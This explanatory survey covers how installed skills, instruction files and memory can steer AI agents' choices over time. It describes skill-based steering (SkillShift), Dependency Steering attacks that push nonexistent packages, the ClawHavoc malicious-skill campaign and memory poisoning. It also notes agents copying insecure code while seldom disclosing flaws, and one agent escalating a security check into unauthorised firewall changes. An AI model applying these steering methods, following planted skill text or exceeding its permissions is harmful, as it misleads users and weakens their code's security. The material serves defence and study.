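# Gradual behavioural drift in AI agents caused by installed instructions and skills

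## Skills, instruction files and what counts as drift

Behavioural drift in an AI agent is a lasting change in how often the agent takes a given kind of action on comparable tasks. One possible cause is the instructions, written by someone else, that people install to extend their agents. These instructions can shift an agent's ordinary choices, such as which library it picks or whether it adds a security check, even when they contain no command that a reviewer would forbid.

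An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks through tools. It can open and edit files, run commands, search the web or send messages. At each step the model reads its context and produces the next action. The context is text that includes the user's request, the results of earlier steps and any instructions from the agent's makers and owner. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for programming, while OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people reach through messaging apps. The model's parameters stay fixed, but the text in the context and the files around the agent vary between sessions, so whoever supplies that text has some influence over what the agent does.

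### What a skill contains and how it loads

Such text is often packaged as a skill, an installable folder of written instructions that an agent loads when it seems relevant to a task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts several dozen agent products that have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Users find skills through registries, public sites or services for sharing them. Registries now list hundreds of thousands of skills, and the major ones require no security review before publication.

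Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares building a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill needs only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a header that gives the skill's name (at most 64 characters) and a description of what it does and when to use it (at most 1,024). The instructions follow in ordinary prose, with no restrictions on their format. The skill's folder may also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents, and assets such as templates.

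An agent loads skills in stages, a design called progressive disclosure. At start-up it reads only the name and description of each installed skill, roughly 100 tokens apiece (a token is a word or a fragment of one). When a task matches a description, the agent loads the whole body of that skill's SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the scripts and reference files only if the task requires them. An agent with twenty skills installed therefore loads the full instructions for only the one or two it is using.

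Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF files. Suppose a user asks the agent to fill in a form. At first the context holds the system prompt (the standing text that precedes any conversation), the list of installed skills and the request. The model runs a command to read the skill's SKILL.md, which points to a second file about forms, and then reads that file. The folder also includes a Python script that extracts the fields from a form. The agent can run the script without loading its source code, so only the output enters the context. Li and colleagues observe that the agent gets a result without seeing what produced it.

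Most agents let the model judge which skill to load, without a fixed rule or keyword match. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of 138,000 SKILL.md files, calls the description the primary routing mechanism. The skill's author writes that description and so influences when the skill loads. Nothing checks that the skill's instructions stay within its scope. Didi and Zavodchik (2026), in *The Top 10 Threats Related to Agent Skills*, list overbroad descriptions among the ways to get a skill selected where it does not belong. A vague description could do the same by accident, putting the skill's text in the context for tasks its author never had in mind.

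Skill text tends to stay in an agent's context once loaded. When a session grows too long for the context, agents summarise or drop the older parts. The official Agent Skills guide advises agent developers to exempt skill text from this pruning because it is "durable behavioral guidance". Claude Code does something similar. According to Anthropic, it puts skill bodies back into the context after summarising a session, but truncates the large ones.

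Didi and Zavodchik also distinguish a skill from a tool. A tool lets an agent do something it otherwise could not, such as query a company's database, while a skill changes how well the agent does things it could already attempt. This matters for drift because a skill mostly affects how an agent does a permitted task, and there is usually more than one acceptable way to do it.

### Standing instruction files and memory

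Skills load on demand, while a standing instruction file loads into the context in every session. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md and can also read AGENTS.md, a filename that several coding agents share. OpenClaw has a file called SOUL.md. Anthropic recommends keeping CLAUDE.md for facts that should hold in every session, such as build commands and "always do X" rules, and aiming for fewer than 200 lines. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* suggests moving a section into a skill once it has grown from a fact into a procedure.

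Memory is different again, because the agent writes it. Claude Code's memory is on by default in local sessions. It stores notes on the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, current projects and where to look for outside information. At the start of each conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index, whichever is less, into the context. It deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files until the user or the agent edits them, so a note can remain after the transcript of the conversation that prompted it has been deleted.

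Both kinds of file influence the agent without binding it. Anthropic describes them as "context, not enforced configuration", and a user who needs to block an action outright has to use software that runs regardless of what the model chooses. A line in a standing instruction file makes some choices more likely across many sessions, but it may have no effect in any particular one.

An agent's persistent state is everything that outlasts a session and can affect later ones. It consists of these files, the agent's settings, any skills it has learned from its own past work, and the code base, which counts because a coding agent reads existing code before it adds more. An agent that can write to disk can alter all of this while following a skill. Li and colleagues point out that if it changes a standing instruction file, the change continues to have an effect in sessions where the skill never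 loads.

### Why a model follows a stranger's guidance

Developers train models to follow instructions and try to teach them whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's scheme, called the chain of command, gives each instruction a level of authority based on whether it came from OpenAI, an application developer or the user. A skill is hard to place in such a ranking because its author is none of these parties, but the user installed it on purpose.

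Li and colleagues argue that the format effectively puts an active skill at the level of the operator, the party that deploys the agent, because the skill's name and description go into the system prompt and the body then extends it. But in many agents the model opens SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool, so the body arrives as a tool result, as a web page or an email would. Either way, nothing in the text shows that a stranger wrote it. How much weight a model gives the body, and how it resolves conflicts with the user's request, varies between models and between the programs that host them.

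The usual protections against hostile text work poorly for skill files. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of them rely on separating instructions from data. A model can learn, for example, to summarise an email and ignore any commands inside it. But a skill file consists entirely of instructions, and *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that a model typically interprets every line as one. Ignoring them all would protect the model from bad skills but make good ones useless. Defences therefore have to distinguish good instructions from bad, which is harder, and Schmotz and colleagues argue that the answer often depends on the setting. For example, sharing a summary with the team is routine when an agent edits internal documentation, but it is a leak when the agent is handling passwords.

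Conflicts of authority may matter less for drift than gaps in what the user specifies. A user who asks for a login page seldom says how the code should store sessions or which package should handle encryption. Under OpenAI's framework, the model should fill in such details itself, and it will often take them from a relevant skill without overriding anyone's instructions.

### A definition of drift

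To put a number on drift, fix the model and a set of comparable tasks, and choose a behaviour b, such as making an insecure choice in code. Let P(b | S, Z) be the rate of b when skill S is available and the persistent state is Z. Write "none" when the skill is absent, Z_0 for the state at installation and Z_t for the state at some later time t. Total drift is the rate at time t minus the baseline rate, and it splits into two parts:

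P(b | S, Z_t) − P(b | none, Z_0) = [P(b | S, Z_0) − P(b | none, Z_0)] + [P(b | S, Z_t) − P(b | S, Z_0)]

The first bracket is the direct effect, the change the skill's text causes while the persistent state is unchanged. The second is the accumulated effect, the further change caused by what has since built up in that state. If the user removes the skill at time T, the remaining change is the residue, P(b | none, Z_T) − P(b | none, Z_0).

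The rates below are invented, purely to show the arithmetic.

| Moment | Skill present | Persistent state | Tasks with an insecure choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | no | Z_0 | 5% |
| Just after installation | yes | Z_0 | 15% |
| Months later | yes | Z_t | 22% |
| After removal | no | Z_T | 11% |

The direct effect is 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points and the accumulated effect is 22 − 15 = 7, for a total drift of 17. Removing the skill lowers the rate of insecure choices to 11%, which is still more than twice the original 5% and leaves a residue of 6 points.

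The accumulated effect (7 points) and the residue (6 points) both come from persistent state, but they differ because the first compares two rates with the skill's text present and the second compares two rates without it. If the skill is removed right after the third measurement, so that the state is the same, the text accounts for 22 − 11 = 11 points at that date, against 10 at the start, which means that text and state reinforce each other slightly. In other cases the gap could be much larger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a skill raises the rate of a behaviour from 5% to 95% on the first day and that months of accumulation raise it to 96%. The accumulated effect is one point. But if the behaviour has by then become embedded in the agent's memory and code, the rate after removal might be 60%, a residue of 55 points. A small accumulated effect therefore does not guarantee that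 removing the skill will return the behaviour to its original rate.

An agent's persistent state changes with any use. Months of ordinary work would have altered the memory and the code base even without the skill, so some of the 7 points and the 6 points might have appeared anyway. Attributing them to the skill requires knowing how the same agent would have performed over the same months without it.

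### Neighbouring harms and other uses of the word

Most of the publicity about harmful skills has concerned theft. In early 2026, a campaign known as ClawHavoc placed 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's main registry, according to *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from the software-security organisation OWASP. The skills targeted passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and server access keys. Li and colleagues report that a later campaign, in July 2026, reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was stopped. Theft of this kind is an identifiable event, and an owner who discovers that a key has been stolen can cancel it. Drift involves no such event, because the agent was already making some insecure choices at the 5% baseline. Someone who inspects one insecure choice after the rate has risen to 22% cannot tell from that case alone whether the skill contributed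 to it.

A single hijacked action also differs from drift. Schmotz and colleagues put harmful instructions into otherwise legitimate skills and counted how often agents carried them out, with success rates of up to 80% on frontier models. This measures whether agents obey a particular bad instruction during a task, but not whether their habits have changed a month later. But an attack that begins as theft can also cause drift, as when ClawHavoc's skills wrote instructions into OpenClaw's memory and SOUL.md files to make them last beyond the session.

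"Drift" has several meanings in this literature. OWASP uses "Update Drift" for changes between versions of a skill, and recommends pinning the skill to one version and verifying the file's digital fingerprint. An unannounced update can cause behavioural drift, but pinning does not rule it out, because the persistent state can keep changing while the skill's text stays the same.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, use "drift" in two further senses. Their "context drift" is the gradual loss of the original task over many interactions, which can happen without an attacker. Their "intent drift" covers a case in which a request for a basic security check escalated, through steps that each looked reasonable, into unauthorised firewall changes and a system outage. Although the escalation was gradual, it diverted only a single task. What they call memory poisoning, where a planted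 rule biases an agent across many sessions, comes closer to drift as defined here.

The definition leaves out motive. Someone might write a skill to weaken the code that other people's agents produce. A company might write one that leads agents towards its own paid service, which some users would regard as advertising and others as a fair default. Or an author might carelessly copy a tutorial example that had its security checks switched off for brevity. Such carelessness is probably common. OWASP reports that the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills, found security flaws in 1,467 of them and confirmed at least 76 malicious payloads. The scan did not measure whether the flaws changed agents' behaviour, and some malicious payloads may have gone unconfirmed. Still, the two counts differ so much that a search for bad intentions would miss many possible causes of drift.

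## How a skill changes an agent's choices without ordering anything forbidden

A skill can influence the choices that a request leaves open, such as which library to use, and it has more room to do so for some choices than for others. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* records which tools Anthropic's Fable 5 model picked in 20 categories when no prompt named one. The model picked Stripe for payments all 21 times and GitHub Actions for automated builds and tests all 55 times. But in eight categories, no answer made up half of the picks. Opus 4.8, a model with training data from the same period, chose the same tool as Fable 5 on only 80% of the prompts given to both. Amplifying sells benchmarks to tool makers, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that they can still get their tools chosen.

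Agents prefer certain options even without a skill. The eight models tested in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) systematically favoured certain libraries and strongly preferred Python to other languages. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 tasks for which several companies offer comparable services, and compared ten models affiliated with one of those companies with three unaffiliated models. Six of the ten chose their own provider's services significantly more often than the unaffiliated models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points when they wrote code from a single prompt. When models worked as agents and built a whole repository, the largest gap was 39.2 points. Because agents already have such preferences, a skill that moves an agent away from its baseline does not necessarily make its choices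 worse.

### Weights, tie-breaks and examples

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Finger on the Scale*, describe an agent's choice as if the agent gave every candidate a score and took the highest:

g(q, c; S) ≈ Σ_j w_j(q, S) · φ_j(q, c)

Here q is the user's request, c is a candidate and S is the skill. The term φ_j is the evidence about the candidate on criterion j, such as how fast a library runs, and w_j is the weight given to that criterion. S appears only in the weights, so the skill changes how much each fact about a candidate counts, but not the facts themselves. The formula describes behaviour, and Li, Chen and colleagues do not claim that a model computes such a sum internally.

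Suppose an agent has to choose between two hypothetical libraries for reading large files, with their merits scored out of ten below. The weight on maturity is always 0.6.

| | Maturity | Speed | Score if speed has weight 0.4 | Score if speed has weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library A | 9 | 5 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Library B | 6 | 9 | 7.2 | 8.1 |

The agent chooses library A over the faster library B until the weight it gives to speed reaches 0.45. A true sentence in a skill about the importance of speed for large files might raise that weight enough to change the choice, even though library A would be as mature as before.

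The size of the change needed depends on how close the options were. If library B had scored 2 for maturity instead of 6, the weight on speed would have had to rise above 1.05. A third library that scored 5 for maturity and 4 for speed would lose to library A under any positive weights, because it is worse on both criteria. A skill could get it chosen only by adding a criterion on which it did well. On this account, skills should have most influence where several options are nearly level, as in Amplifying's eight contested categories, and least where one option is far ahead.

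The same arithmetic applies when one of the criteria is security. A skill that gives extra weight to short code could lead an agent to choose a version without an input check over one with the check, even if the skill never mentions security. Only measurement can show whether ordinary skills do this in practice.

Unlike a weight, a tie-break rule such as "If both libraries fit, prefer the one with fewer dependencies" applies only when the agent rates the candidates as roughly equal. How often it applies depends on the model, since one model might treat scores of 7.4 and 7.2 as a tie while another treats 7.4 as clearly better. Such a rule is easy to defend to a reviewer because it is meant to decide only cases where either answer would do. But if most of an agent's choices are of that kind, the rule can decide most of them.

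A skill that shows a request together with the library chosen for it can also give the model a pattern for applying a general principle to new requests. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* warns that agents reproduce the code examples in skill documents, and that malicious patterns can become "best practices" in this way. An example can also tie a name to a kind of task, and the formula has no term for that association. A model may pick library B because it has just read three examples in which B was the answer, without giving speed any more weight than before. One way to test for this is to swap the names of the two libraries and leave their attributes in place. If the agent's choice follows the attributes, the skill has changed the weight it gives those attributes, whereas a choice that follows the name shows that the skill has created an association.

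Sales language in a candidate's own description can also sway an agent. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, added praise with no checkable claims to the listings of software tools, and two small OpenAI models then picked the praised tool about 43 percentage points more often. When a tool could not do the job because of a numeric limit such as file size, praise raised the rate at which one of the models picked it from 16% to 51% of trials. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, found that rewording a skill's description led agents to select it over a functionally identical skill in 77.6% of paired trials. A reviewer can see such praise in the listing it promotes, but inspecting the listings will not reveal a skill that changes how the agent weighs all the candidates.

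### The SkillShift experiment

Li, Chen and colleagues tested this kind of influence in an experiment called SkillShift. In one task, an agent recommended a sports product from a fixed list, and the target was the brand Li-Ning. In the other, it chose one of five Python packages for tabular data (pandas, dask, polars, modin and datatable), and the target was polars. The agent answered each task's 50 requests three times with a clean skill and three times with a version containing extra guidance on how to choose, for a total of 150 answers per condition in each task. The requests, the candidates, their descriptions and their order stayed the same. The added guidance could not order the agent to choose the target, and it could name the target only in examples.

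With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of answers choosing Li-Ning rose from 37% to 81%, and the share choosing polars rose from under 1% to 63%. All 300 answers given with the altered skills named a candidate from the list in the required format, so they would all have passed a format check.

Twenty of the 50 requests in each task were not used to prepare the guidance. In separate runs on these 20, the agent chose Li-Ning 80% of the time and polars 75% of the time. The samples are small, and the three answers to each request are not independent. But even if all three always agreed, leaving only 50 independent observations, the sampling error on the 63% figure would be about ±13 percentage points, far less than the gain.

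The gains of 44 and 63 points are relative to a clean skill, whereas the direct effect defined earlier is relative to no skill. This hardly matters for polars, because the agent never chose it without a skill. In the shopping task, the agent without a skill chose Li-Ning in 33% of answers, but a sixth of its answers were invalid and counted as misses. It chose Li-Ning in 40% of the valid answers. The direct effect in shopping is therefore between 41 and 48 points, depending on how one treats the invalid answers.

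Li, Chen and colleagues then gave the same skills, unchanged, to five other models and two complete agents. The last two rows of the table show the agents, with each agent's model in brackets.

| System | Chose Li-Ning, clean → altered skill | Chose polars, clean → altered skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% → 81% | 0% → 63% |
| DeepSeek v4-Flash | 41% → 71% | 1% → 80% |
| GLM-4.7 | 51% → 71% | 0% → 90% |
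| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% → 91% | 0% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 35% → 68% | 2% → 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% → 56% | 7% → 75% |
| Claude Code (Haiku 4.5) | 41% → 70% | 1% → 61% |
| Codex-compatible agent (DeepSeek v4-Flash) | 44% → 73% | 0% → 94% |

The favoured option was chosen more often in every case, and at least 93% of the answers given with the altered skills were valid. The gain ranged from 20 points for GLM-4.7 in shopping to 100 for Gemini 3 Flash in Python. Four of the six models are the fast, cheap versions in their families, so the figures may not apply to the most capable models. In shopping, Claude Code showed a smaller gain than Haiku 4.5 did on its own (29 points against 44). A complete agent adds its own prompts and procedures to a skill, which may have weakened the effect.

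To see which parts of the guidance mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. In the shopping task, the Li-Ning share fell by 30 points without the guidance on what suits a product to a task, by 28 without the examples and by 36 without the cues associated with the brand. It fell by only 2 points without the tie-break rules, which could be chance. The share was 34% when they replaced the guidance with neutral text of similar length, so the skill's length does not explain the result. The three large drops add up to 94 points, about twice the whole effect, so the parts must depend heavily on one another. In the Python task, removing all the examples reduced the 63-point effect by 33 points, and removing any other single part reduced it by less than 7.

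These results only partly support the weighted-criteria account. The worked examples in the altered skills name the favoured option as the right choice, so some of the effect may come from association with a name. A cruder skill stuffed with keywords reached 77% in shopping, almost as much as the full version, though it produced more invalid answers. The same approach reached only 5% in Python. Repetition might therefore explain much of the shopping result, but it cannot explain the Python result.

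Li, Chen and colleagues also ran six security scanners on the skills, and none distinguished an altered skill from its clean counterpart. In the Python task, one scanner did flag the clean skill, but for an unrelated reason. For comparison, the researchers wrote skills that openly ordered the agent to choose the target, and four of the six scanners flagged these in each task. Three public registries, Tencent's SkillHub, ClawHub and vskill, accepted the altered skills without any warning about the steering. SkillHub blocked the skills with open orders, ClawHub marked them as suspicious but left them available, and vskill passed them. The test used one pair of skills per task, and one scanner ran in a reduced configuration, so it is not a benchmark of the scanners. The results do fit the altered text, which contains no command for a scanner to flag.

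Polars is a legitimate package, and favouring it does not in itself make code insecure. The choice may have lowered the quality of the code. An automated judge scored 50 pieces of code written with each version of the Python skill, and the average fell from 0.558 to 0.506, while the share scoring at least 0.7 fell from 28% to 12%. But the judge was a language model that read each piece once, and nobody ran the code, so Li, Chen and colleagues describe this as a lower score and do not claim that the code worked less well.

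The experiment shows an immediate shift but provides no evidence that it grows over time. The researchers compared answers to the same requests under two fixed versions of a skill. They did not follow an agent through months of work in which its memory or code base could change. Even a constant shift has effects that accumulate over many choices. If an agent made 100 similar package choices at the Python rates, it would write polars into the code about 63 times instead of at most once.

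### Requiring a package and preferring one

A skill can also steer an agent towards a package that no informed user would accept. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install it. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, showed that an attacker can cause this error deliberately by altering a skill. The altered skill leads a coding agent to import a package of the attacker's choosing during ordinary tasks, an attack they call Dependency Steering. They tested it on five open models, using a target package that did not exist.

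On requests about popular Python packages, the target package appeared in 35% of answers from Phi-4-mini, the least affected model, and in 100% of answers from the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model. On requests taken from the most popular Stack Overflow questions of all time, it appeared in 21% to 62% of answers, depending on the model. These rates are best read as an upper bound, because the researchers did not penalise conspicuous wording in these runs. They also measured only whether the package appeared in the agent's output, not whether it was then installed, and they did not test closed commercial agents.

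According to Li, Chen and colleagues, Dependency Steering works mainly on hard constraints, while SkillShift works on softer preferences. A hard constraint adds or removes options before the agent weighs them. SkillShift left all five packages available and changed their ranking. In practice the boundary is less clear, because even an explicit recommendation only makes a choice more likely, and how much more depends on the model. When Liu and colleagues wrote a recommendation for the target package into the skill, Llama-3.1-8B used the package in 7% of answers and the largest Qwen model used it in 88%, on the same set of requests.

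Dependency Steering is easier for a reviewer to check than SkillShift because it needs the package's name in some recognisable form. Its effect fell to zero when the researchers removed or heavily obscured the name. A reviewer can look the name up and find that the package does not exist, or that a stranger published it last week. The same search for polars would find a real package with real merits. Scanners also did somewhat better against Dependency Steering than against SkillShift. Of three tools that check a skill's text against fixed patterns, two found nothing and one reported a low risk. One of four tools based on language models or agents recognised the skills as malicious, as did a product that runs a skill in an isolated environment and monitors its behaviour.

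Liu and colleagues also found that for most models the effect weakened as the skill grew longer. The same instruction may therefore matter less in a long skill than in a short one, which makes it hard to judge an instruction's influence by reading it on its own.

### When an honest preference becomes an undisclosed objective

Li, Chen and colleagues propose a standard called Skill Policy Integrity, which a steered skill fails. It requires the behaviour a skill induces to stay faithful to the skill's declared function and to the objective the user authorised, so that any change in behaviour can be attributed to context relevant to the task. A skill violates the standard if a third party's undisclosed objective systematically influences the agent's choices, even when the task, the available actions and the output format stay the same.

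An undisclosed objective is a fact about a skill's author, and the skill's text may not reveal it. A data engineer who has used polars for years might think that most people choose other packages out of habit, and write a skill that recommends polars. A marketer with a stake in polars could publish an identical file, and agents would behave the same way with either copy. The engineer could argue that her skill corrects a bias, since the agents in SkillShift almost never chose polars without encouragement.

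Sometimes a skill's declared function is enough to show that an instruction doesn't belong in it, even if the author's motive is unknown. The clean shopping skill in SkillShift is described as a way to fetch candidates, and it leaves the final recommendation to another part of the system. Guidance on which brand to pick goes beyond that function, whoever wrote it. The Python skill is different because its declared job is to choose a package, so criteria for choosing belong in it.

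Disclosure settles more of these cases. If the engineer's description opens with "recommends polars for most table work", a user who reads it and installs the skill has accepted the preference. The marketer would also have to disclose his stake, because the user cannot infer it from the recommendation. Telling the agent may help too. In an exploratory test by Wang, a "Sponsored" label reduced picks of the promoted tool by 26 to 34 points in four of five models, whereas a general warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one. But that label was attached to a tool's listing, and an agent might give less weight to a similar notice inside a skill, whose text it is supposed to follow.

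A user can also test whether the agent's choice still responds to the task. For example, an honest guide to polars should let the agent choose pandas when a project depends on software that accepts only pandas tables. The examples in SkillShift's Python skill all end with polars, which is evidence against it, though an enthusiast might write an equally one-sided list. The test can also miss paid promotion. In the case of the two invented libraries, someone paid to promote library B could write a skill that stressed speed and contained only true statements. The agent would still switch to library A whenever A was faster, so the skill would pass, and the user would have to rely on the author to disclose the payment.

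## How insecure practices spread through the code an agent writes

Code that an agent writes while following a skill stays in the repository. The agent may read that code before later tasks, even ones for which the skill never loads, so an insecure practice could spread. Suppose a skill explains how to call a company's internal web services, and its example code turns off certificate checks, with the comment "for development". The skill's author may have meant no harm, because test servers often use certificates that fail these checks. But the checks confirm that a program has reached the intended server, and without them, someone who controls part of the network can impersonate the server and read or alter the traffic.

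A user then asks the agent for code that fetches data from the billing service. The agent loads the skill and adapts its example, including the disabled check. The new code passes its tests because none of them simulates an impostor server. Some weeks later, the user asks for a connection to the payroll service. This time the skill does not load, but the agent searches the repository for how the project calls other services and copies the approach in the billing code. The repository now contains two examples for the next request. If someone later asks the agent to remove the duplication, it may move the calls into one shared function, and calls to every service added after that will skip the check even if the agent copies no code.

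The first step is that agents copy the examples in skills, which ramimac.me warned about. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) builds on the same tendency. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a secure or vulnerable example function in the prompt changed the security of the code that GitHub Copilot suggested. A skill's example reaches the model in much the same way, as text in its context.

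Flawed skills are common enough to make this kind of spread plausible. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 skills and found at least one risky pattern in 26.1% of them. That figure includes both malicious skills and careless habits, such as not specifying the exact version of a dependency. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) confirmed 315 skills whose scripts could let an agent's input run unintended commands. Risky patterns seem rarer in standing instruction files. In a sample of rules files for the Cursor code editor, *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) classed about 1.5% of labelled passages as security smells, or signs of a possible problem. Like Snyk's scan, these counts do not measure how often agents reproduce such flaws in new code.

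### How existing code affects new code

Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested the second step, from old code to new code. They gave agents identical tasks in versions of a repository that differed only in the security of related code, so they could attribute differences in the results to that code. They did not test skills, so their findings apply to skills only if we assume that insecure code written under a skill's influence affects later tasks the way other insecure code does.

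Their measure, pass^sec, is the share of attempts that produce code which both works and shows no flaw under test:

pass^sec(C) = E_t E_y [ pass_t(y) · Π_v sec_t^v(y) ]

Here C is the version of the repository, t is a task and y is the code an agent wrote for it. The term pass_t(y) is 1 if the code works and 0 otherwise, and sec_t^v(y) is 1 if the tests find no security flaw of type v. The two E's are averages over tasks and over repeated attempts. An attempt scores 1 only if it passes everything, so broken code counts as a failure even when it contains no security flaw. The differences below are in percentage points of this measure.

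In the first of two settings, the agents wrote 96 web backends, covering 24 applications in four programming frameworks each. The security tests covered seven types of flaw, including database injection, poorly protected credentials and missing permission checks, but not certificate checks. In two conditions, neighbouring folders held up to five finished applications, in secure versions in one condition and insecure versions in the other. The new backend did not depend on any of them. The third condition had no neighbouring applications. The agents were Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 or GLM 5.3, and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, and each attempted every task three times per condition.

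Insecure neighbours lowered pass^sec by an average of 3.4 points compared with no neighbours. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Each agent's rate is based on 288 attempts, so chance could explain a drop of this size in any single agent. Chance is less likely to explain the drops in all three, especially as all three agents' scores fell further when they were told to follow the existing style. Secure neighbours raised pass^sec by an average of 4.4 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most, at 9.0 points.

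The second setting used real C and C++ projects, including the video library FFmpeg and the smart-card software OpenSC. Sun and colleagues took 20 known memory-safety bugs, removed the code around each one and asked the agents to rewrite it from a description that did not mention the bug. Each task had one version in which similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safeguard and one in which it did not. An attempt succeeded if the project built and an input known to trigger the bug no longer crashed it. This setting added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to the other three models, and each model made five attempts per task.

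One OpenSC task required a function that extends a file path by two bytes. A file for a different smart card already had such a function. In the secure version, that function first checked whether the path had room for two more bytes. GPT-5.6 Sol copied the block with the check, and its code withstood the test input. In the insecure version, the function had no check, and the code the model copied from it crashed.

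Across the 20 pairs, pass^sec was on average 35.4 points lower with insecure related code than with secure related code. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points and was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score fell from 91% to 42%. The comparable gap in the backend tasks, between secure and insecure neighbours, was 7.8 points; the 3.4-point gap reported for those tasks was between insecure neighbours and none. Sun and colleagues suggest that the C/C++ gap is larger because those tasks require reading the surrounding code, whereas the neighbouring backends were only examples. The choice of tasks may also have widened the gap, because every C/C++ task involved a place where human programmers had already made a mistake and where the project had similar code to copy. The gap in everyday programming could therefore be smaller.

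Flaws spread mainly to code where the same kind of flaw was possible. Neighbours whose flaws could not occur in the new application had only small and inconsistent effects. A disabled certificate check would therefore probably spread to other code that opens connections, but not make an agent careless about database queries. When the prompt asked agents to follow the existing style, five neighbours had a larger effect than one, whether it made the new code more or less secure.

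### Instructions to follow existing style

Sun and colleagues also varied the prompt. One version asked agents to follow the repository's structure and code style, another told them not to bring in bugs from existing code, and a third added a general reminder to follow security best practices. In the C/C++ tasks, the gap between secure and insecure related code changed as follows:

| Added to the prompt | Gap in pass^sec, range over five agents |
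|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the existing style | 39 to 55 points |
| A warning about bugs or a general security reminder | 11 to 32 points |

The request to follow existing style also raised GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbours in the backend tasks from 4.5 to 9.0 points, while increasing the benefit of secure neighbours for all three agents. Such a request is normal in skills and standing instruction files, and it mentions no insecure practice. Its effect would depend on whether the repository's existing code is secure, so a reviewer who sees only the skill cannot tell whether it will help or harm.

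The warning about bugs made agents rely less on existing code, whether secure or insecure. In the backend tasks with insecure neighbouring code, it brought Opus 5 back to the score it had without neighbouring code, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and did not help GPT-5.6 Sol. But all three models also gained less from secure neighbouring code with the warning than with the request to follow existing style. The general reminder raised scores overall, but agents still did worse when the related code was insecure. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every C/C++ attempt when the related code was secure, but in only 68% when it was insecure.

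### Recognising a flaw and avoiding it

The agents could often identify flaws in code they had just written. Sun and colleagues returned to the conversations in which GLM 5.3, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had written flawed C/C++ code in the insecure repositories, and asked each agent whether its code contained any bugs. The agents named the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the agents answered that they had followed other code with a similar flaw. Explanations given afterwards are weak evidence of cause, but these agree with the paired comparison.

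Agents rarely mentioned the flaw without being asked. Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of its flawed implementations and Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three models never did. The 69.9% figure may also overstate how well the agents review code, because Sun and colleagues asked only about code that was flawed. It does not show how often the same agents would report a bug in sound code.

It does show that the agent usually had the knowledge but did not use it when writing the code. *SecureVibe* (2026) found a related pattern in GPT-5.6 Sol's work records, where among working solutions, the model had more often planned for the specific threat, written a safeguard against it and tested the result when the solution was secure. Passing the security test correlated with planning at 0.29, writing the safeguard at 0.47 and testing at 0.20, so an agent that takes these steps still fails fairly often.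 Copying an existing function may make these steps easy to skip, since the function already appears to solve the problem.

Correcting an agent's insecure code in one session does little to prevent the same type of flaw in the next. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) showed Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code the security tests their code had failed, and the agents repaired 85.7% of the flaws. In a new session, on another task open to the same type of flaw, they introduced it in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure. When the original conversation continued, the rate fell from 36.7% to 13.9% on a variant of the same problem but did not fall on a different problem. All three agents ran on one model, Qwen3.6, so stronger models may retain more. Still, unless someone records the correction, the next session starts without it but can copy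 the existing code, including any remaining flaws.

Agents also find it harder to spot flaws in code they did not just write. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 public security skills on 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. Claude Code, with four models, correctly identified the function, statement and type of flaw in 11.1% of 14,800 runs. The models and flaws differed from those in the ETH Zurich study, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But an agent that can spot a missing check in code it has just written may well miss one in the older code it copied from.

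### How written guidance changes vulnerability rates

Guo and colleagues also tested instructions more directly, by adding security guidance to the prompt and counting how often the agents' working code contained the flaw.

| Guidance added | Runs that produced the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 of OWASP's secure coding principles | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% |
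| The relevant principle, restated for that class of code | 16.7% |
| Guidance written for the particular task | 6.9% |

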